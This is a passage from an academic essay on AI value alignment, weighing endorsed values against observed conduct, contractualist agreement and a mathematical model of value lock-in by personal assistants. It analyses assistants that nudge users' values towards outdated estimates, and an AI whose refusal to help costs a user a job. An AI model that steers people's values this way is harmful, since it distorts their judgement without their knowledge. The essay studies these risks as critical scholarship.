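Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that AI should follow what people aspire to rather than what their behaviour reveals. They note that people say they want accurate answers but tend to reward flattering ones. They propose a minimum standard that no local majority could override, under which AI should help its users as competently as possible within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Beyond that minimum, it should adapt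 to local conventions and to legitimate differences, such as how much weight people give to the family or the individual.

Corruption is one of Kazeev and Phan's main examples. In one survey, roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through personal connections, or *wasta*. Fewer than half of those in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan call these preferences "rational adaptations to extractive institutions", and argue that a machine that helped people adapt would strengthen those institutions.

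The first figure measures what people say others do, not what they prefer. Someone who says that *wasta* is common may hate it. The second figure is closer to a personal judgement, but a person can excuse an underpaid clerk for taking a bribe without wanting to live in a country where bribery is normal. This distinction supports Kazeev and Phan's case, because if many people use connections only because everyone else does, a machine that refuses to help goes against their conduct but not their values. The refusal could still harm a user who loses a job to someone whose assistant does help.

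Their figures on punishing children also suggest a gap between conduct and endorsement. They cite UNICEF reports that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, but only about 30 per cent of adults believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A machine that watched families might infer that most parents approve of it. The two figures are not directly comparable, though. Some parents approve of a slap without thinking it necessary, and others hit a child in anger and regret it.

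Kazeev and Phan do not always defer to endorsement either. They defend their floor mainly by arguing that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. A machine built to their design would not deceive people for their own good, even if an idealised humanity would want it to.

### When pressure shapes what people endorse

The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), discussed people who stop wanting what they cannot have. The title refers to the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Elster called preferences that change in this way adaptive preferences. He meant that people adjust unconsciously, unlike someone who deliberately trains himself to enjoy what he can afford.

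If people adapt to norms in this way, a machine that tries to infer what they want, instead of just observing their compliance, may find only another effect of the norm. In rural Bangladesh, more than half the wives in Iversen and colleagues' survey disapproved of the wife in the household working outside the home. Some may have reached that view after considering the matter, while others may have stopped wanting something their families would never have allowed. Both groups could sincerely give the same answer, so secrecy, which helps against preference falsification, would not distinguish them.

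One reply is to count an endorsement only if it did not come from pressure. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes separating changes of mind that people would endorse on reflection from those that result from pressure or manipulation. One sign of a genuine improvement is that the person sees the new value as correcting an error or omission in the old one. But the fox in the sour grapes fable could pass this test, since he thinks he was wrong about the grapes. A woman who has given up hope of selling fish in the market may say, and believe, that she once failed to see how unsafe it was, and she may be right.

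A stricter rule that excluded every value that came from social pressure would exclude too much. People learn honesty, for example, from parents who scold them for lying. If Leibo and colleagues are right that norms and institutions produce people's values, hardly any value would pass.

A better response is to let people reconsider when their options change. If the women in Bangladesh disapprove of outside work only because they cannot have it, some should change their minds once they can. A machine could tell them about jobs without urging them to apply, much as the job service in Riyadh did. If a woman turned down a safe job that was within reach, her refusal would be better evidence that she endorses the norm than her answer to a survey. It would not be conclusive, because a preference may outlast the constraint that produced it, and a job is not within reach if her family would punish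 her for taking it.

The other objection is that there may be no single private opinion behind a person's compliance. Ross and Wang's 2025 paper applies the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of explaining and predicting what someone does by attributing beliefs and desires to her, to preference falsification. On this view, a preference is a pattern in how a person behaves across situations, not an object in her head that a good enough instrument could detect. A man who dislikes ties in one setting and defends them in another may therefore not be hiding his real opinion in either.

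Someone who wants machines to follow endorsed values can accept most of this. She doesn't need an inner object, because patterns of behaviour are enough to distinguish the reluctant man from the keen one. The reluctant man takes off his tie when he is alone and votes against the dress code in a secret ballot, and the keen man does neither. But the patterns may conflict. A man might go without a tie when alone and still vote to keep the dress code, and a machine would then have to decide which matters more. The vote seems more relevant to a decision about the dress code, and what he does alone seems more relevant to choosing him a birthday present. That choice depends on what the machine is doing for him, so further study of his behaviour would not justify it.

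### Following standards that people would agree to

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a third approach. They argue that a machine should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. Neither present norms nor private values would be decisive. They object to adding up preferences partly because the total may not match people's welfare or what they would find acceptable, and partly because people could gain by misreporting what they want. Different machines could follow different standards, and people could agree on the standards while still wanting different things.

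This is a form of contractualism, the view that the right principles are those that people would agree to under suitable conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, turn it into a method for machines with limited time and computing power. In their version, people join an agreement freely because each expects to be better off than without it. One way to find the best agreement is to choose the arrangement x that maximises the product of everyone's gains:

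Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

Here Δuᵢ(x) is how much person i gains compared with no agreement. Suppose a worker and his manager are renegotiating a dress code that requires ties every day, and the code stays in place if they fail to agree.

| New rule | Worker's gain | Manager's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Ties only for meetings with clients | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The second rule is better by this standard, although the two people's total gain would be the same under either rule. But if the worker has always claimed to like ties, a machine that treats this claim as true will estimate that he would lose from either change. It will therefore keep the present code, which leaves both people worse off than they could be.

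Public agreement can therefore be as insincere as public conduct. Levine and colleagues require an agreement to be free from deception, manipulation and coercion, which rules out agreements that people accept for fear of punishment. Pluralistic ignorance is harder to exclude because it can arise without threats or trickery. Ten men could all agree to a dress code that none of them likes because each assumes that the others want it.

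A contractualist can answer that the ideal bargainers have perfect information, so they would know one another's real opinions. That answer works for the ideal, but machines would use approximations to it, and these differ in how far they depend on what people say in public:

- People can bargain in person, for example in a citizens' assembly. If they speak in turn, they may conform, as Franzen and Mader's participants did when they answered political questions aloud.
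- A machine can simulate the bargain using a model of each person. If it built the models from public conduct, the simulated people will repeat the same insincere opinions.
- A machine can ask what would happen if everyone followed a given rule. This helps with an unpopular norm, because nobody in the imagined office has to be the first to stop wearing a tie. It still has to know how each man would feel about an office without ties.
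- A machine can apply rules that people agreed on earlier. It then inherits any insincerity in the original agreement, and nobody checks whether people have changed their minds.

Levine and colleagues propose that the machine choose the method with the greatest expected benefit after subtracting the value of the resources it uses. This calculation can go wrong when most people falsify their opinions, because the machine would be least likely to check for opposition where people hid it best. Suppose a secret ballot uses resources worth 1 unit and would lead to a change worth 6 units if most people oppose the norm. The ballot is worth holding if the chance that they do is more than one in six. A machine that has watched everyone praise the norm for years might put that chance at one in twenty and decide not to hold the ballot.

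Designers could instead require a secret ballot at fixed intervals, even when people seem to agree. Public pledges can also help end a norm, as in Mackie's account of footbinding, even if they are poor evidence of opinion.

Kazeev and Phan raise a different objection, that people with bad values may negotiate rules that reflect those values. If everyone in the negotiation accepts bribes, they may agree on rules that permit bribery. Contractualists can answer that the people who suffer from bribery are also entitled to take part. But taking part protects them only if they can refuse without ending up much worse off. The standard measures each person's gain against what she would have without an agreement, so someone with very poor alternatives can gain from terms she thinks unjust. Her sincere agreement to those terms would not show that she endorsed them.

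### How machines could slow changes in values

Whichever approach designers choose, a machine has to learn from what people have already done or said. This could lead to value lock-in, in which people's values stop adapting when their circumstances change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model this risk mathematically in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant and a set of values represented by a list of 60 numbers.

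Let V be a person's values, M the assistant's estimate of them, N the average values of the person's neighbours, and E the values that would serve the person best in present conditions. At each step, V changes as follows:

new V = V + random change + w_soc(N − V) + α(M − V) + w_learn(E − V)

The last three terms pull the person towards the neighbours, towards the assistant's estimate and towards what works in practice. The assistant meanwhile updates its estimate:

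new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

If λ is 0.1, each update closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the person's actual values. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but α measures how strongly the assistant influences the person, not how well the assistant serves them.

Suppose E moves steadily by an amount v at each step, and leave out neighbours and random changes. After a while, the person and the assistant both move at the same speed as E, but the assistant is always v/λ behind the person. It therefore pulls the person back by αv/λ at each step. To keep up, the person has to learn enough to make up for this as well as for the movement of E. This happens when the gap between V and E reaches

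v(α + λ)/(λ × w_learn)

With v = 0.002 and w_learn = 0.05, the gap depends on the assistant as follows:

| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | How far the person lags behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that under steady change, any fixed α above zero leaves people worse off, and a larger α does more harm. A faster learning rate reduces the damage. People may not notice the problem because in the model they judge an assistant by how well its estimate matches their current values. In the second row, the estimate is only 0.02 behind the person. With the paper's usual settings, the person would keep using the assistant more than 99 per cent of the time, although the person's values and the assistant's estimate are both out of date.

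This result follows largely from how the model works. The assistant can only pull people towards its record of their past and gives them no new information, so less of its influence is always better. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI changed people's views. In one, short conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is good evidence that AI can influence beliefs, but the language model was used to argue against what people already thought. The experiment does not show that an assistant that reflects its users' values back to them will stop those values from changing.

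The delay can also affect society as a whole. In an extended version of the model, institutions respond to people's average values, so they change slowly when people do. Suppose institutions move towards average opinion at the same rate as people learn from experience. Without any influence from assistants, society would change at half the speed that outside conditions alone would produce. If α and λ were equal, it would change at a third of that speed. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. They also find that assistants that follow values chosen by their developer pull different communities towards a single standard, even when the communities have little influence on one another.

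The proposed remedy is adaptive alignment, in which the assistant reduces its influence when a person's values no longer suit the conditions, and learns faster until the person has caught up. In the simulations, this prevents lock-in after a sudden shock. But the assistant has to measure how far the person's values are from suiting the conditions, so it must already know which values would serve the person best, and working that out is a harder problem than preventing lock-in.

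E also has two roles in the model. It stands for the values that would benefit people most, but Tomašev and colleagues also describe people who depart from it as departing from their society's norms. These values and norms differ when a norm is unpopular. The dress code, for example, is in force even though everyone would be better off without it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society can sometimes be a moral duty, but their equations cannot represent someone who benefits from resisting.

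The model also does not separate compliance from held values. The assistant learns directly from V, the values a person actually holds. A real assistant would instead see the person's conduct, which may differ from V because of social pressure.

A small change to the equations suggests what could follow. Let +1 mean that a man likes ties and −1 that he dislikes them. He starts at −1 but always wears one to work, so an assistant that learns from his conduct ends up with an estimate of +1. Its influence pulls him towards +1 with strength α = 0.1, while his own discomfort pulls him towards −1 with strength 0.05. He settles where the two forces balance:

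0.1(1 − V) = 0.05(V + 1)

This gives V = 0.33, a mild liking for ties. If α were only 0.02, he would settle at −0.43 and still dislike them, though less than before. Nobody has tested whether assistants affect people in this way. If they do, he would honestly support the dress code in a secret ballot held after the change.
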